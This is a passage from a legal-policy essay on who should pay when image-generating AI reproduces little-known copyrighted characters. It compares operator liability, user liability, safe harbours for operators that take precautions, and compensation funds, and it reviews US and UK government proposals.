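Sometimes the detail enters the training data through another user's upload. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes a scenario in which an author emails an unpublished novel to a friend. The friend uploads it to an AI system to get feedback, the company trains on the upload by default, and the next version reproduces key excerpts. The author loses a $100,000 book deal. The friend could have opted out of training, the company could have asked for consent, and the author had forgotten his publisher's advice to use view-only links.

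A LoRA file or reference image could complicate the guardian's history in the same way. *Talkin Bout AI Generation* points out that choices at one stage of the supply chain change the copyright risks at others, so compliance depends on coordination across stages. A court could trace the lantern to a fan's file fairly easily, but it would still have to decide how much to blame the operator for installing the file without checking it.

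### A safe harbour for operators that take precautions

A safe harbour would protect companies that take specified precautions, even if an infringing picture occasionally gets through. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that rules based on intent fit AI poorly because AI programs have no intentions. They would instead ask whether the people who design and use the technology took reasonable care.

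Ayres and Balkin would make reasonable precautions a condition of the fair use defence for AI companies. A court would examine a company's overall efforts instead of judging each output separately. The company might have to filter prompts and outputs, update those filters when copyright owners ask, and remove material on request. They note that developers already have the training works and can compare outputs with them.

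*From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) proposes different duties for different companies. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would curate it, reduce memorisation and watermark outputs. Companies that deploy models would run adaptable filters, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers. A new division of the US Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards.

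Other scholars would use more general standards. The University of Texas professor favours negligence because responding to individual notices ignores companies' design choices. Goodyear would treat the AI system as a fictitious legal person and the direct infringer. The system's developer would be secondarily liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. After learning of an infringement, the developer would also have to prevent similar copies, a duty Goodyear calls "notice-and-revision". That duty would suit the guardian better than an ordinary takedown, which deletes only one picture. But treating the system as a person adds little, because the system has no money and lawmakers could impose the same duty on the company directly.

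The main weakness of a safe harbour is that an operator could meet the official standard with filters that cover only famous characters. *Governing Copyright Responsibly* found that the governance documents it examined assign duties along the supply chain but do not consistently specify what happens when nobody performs them. To be useful for little-known works, a standard would need to require that filters be tested on obscure characters and that the failure rate be published.

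Small companies might also struggle to meet the standard. Goodyear warns that automatic liability for every infringing output could deter new companies and strengthen leaders such as OpenAI and Meta. A compulsory check could have the same effect. At $1 million a month, it would add 10 cents per picture for a service that makes ten million pictures a month, but $10 per picture for one that makes 100,000. Even 10 cents is ten times what Hailuo AI earns per image on its largest plan. Small companies could share a checking service that charges per picture, but exempting them altogether would encourage users to move to whichever service filters least.

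### Compensation from a fund

A safe harbour could leave the owner of the old games without compensation from the operator, so lawmakers might combine it with a fund for small owners. Collective licensing offers a partial model. Organisations such as ASCAP collect fees for songwriters and publishers, and Ayres and Balkin suggest that AI companies might support something similar. They also recognise that it would work best for large owners. Training data includes works by countless individuals, some of whom nobody can locate, while existing organisations rely on their industry having relatively few major owners.

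A compensation fund would need to identify an owner only after someone had found a copy. In the invented example, the central check misses 500 of the 1,000 infringing pictures of little-known characters. Paying $1,500 for each would cost $750,000 a month, or 7.5 cents for every picture the service makes. If owners discovered only one in a hundred of these copies, the fund would pay five claims, or $7,500, less than a tenth of a cent per picture. A small levy would therefore cover the claims only if most owners never learned of the copying.

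A fund would also attract opportunistic claims, as would any rule that lets owners sue a wealthy company. Someone could buy the rights to many forgotten games with mostly stock designs, prompt image services until something similar appeared, and demand slightly less than it would cost to defend a lawsuit. *AI and the law* predicts that generative AI will mainly change the cost of litigation, and such demands could become very cheap to write. The duty to consider fair use before sending a takedown notice offers little protection because, as *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes, the person challenging the notice must prove bad faith.

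The fund could require claimants to show that a real customer received the picture and to identify protected details that were not in the prompt and are uncommon in the genre. The owner of the forest guardian could point to the lantern and keys, while the owner of a plain antlered figure would have no such details to list. These conditions would also exclude some honest owners, especially those who find a copy but cannot obtain the prompt.

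### Three users under the four rules

The table assumes that the model learned from the old games, that the picture infringes and that the user publishes it before receiving a letter. For the safe harbour, it also assumes that the operator took the required precautions.

| Rule | User typed the guardian's name | User described the mask, lantern and keys | User asked for an antlered guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
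| Operator pays for unrequested matches | User pays | User pays for the details in the prompt | Operator pays |
| User who publishes pays | User pays | User pays | User pays |
| Responsibility divided, in Pager's version | User and company are liable | Company is liable; user is too if they had the guardian in mind | Company is liable |
| Safe harbour for operators | User pays | User pays | User pays, unless a fund does |

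All four rules hold the first user responsible, so the choice between them matters less when someone deliberately requests a famous character. The second user is harder to judge. Someone who describes the guardian to get around a name filter deserves the same treatment as someone who types the name, but another person may have invented all three details. Saved sketches could help tell these two people apart.

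The partners are in the position of the third user, for whom the rules differ most. A safe harbour that protects only operators leaves them as badly off as a rule that makes every publisher pay. To help them, lawmakers would also have to excuse users who took reasonable care, or let a fund pay for them. The partners should still pay for sales they make after receiving a well-documented letter, because they can then recognise the guardian and stop using it.

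### What governments have proposed

The United States and the United Kingdom have not chosen between these rules. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (May 2025) reported that Part 4 of the U.S. Copyright Office's study would address infringement liability. In February 2026, the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page still listed only three parts, on digital replicas, copyright in generated works, and training.

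The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, treats outputs mainly as a transparency issue. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* explains that the government prefers industry tools, standards and a working group on labelling to immediate legislation. Players would learn from a label that a model had made the forest guardian. The partners already knew that, and the label would not have shown them whose character it was.
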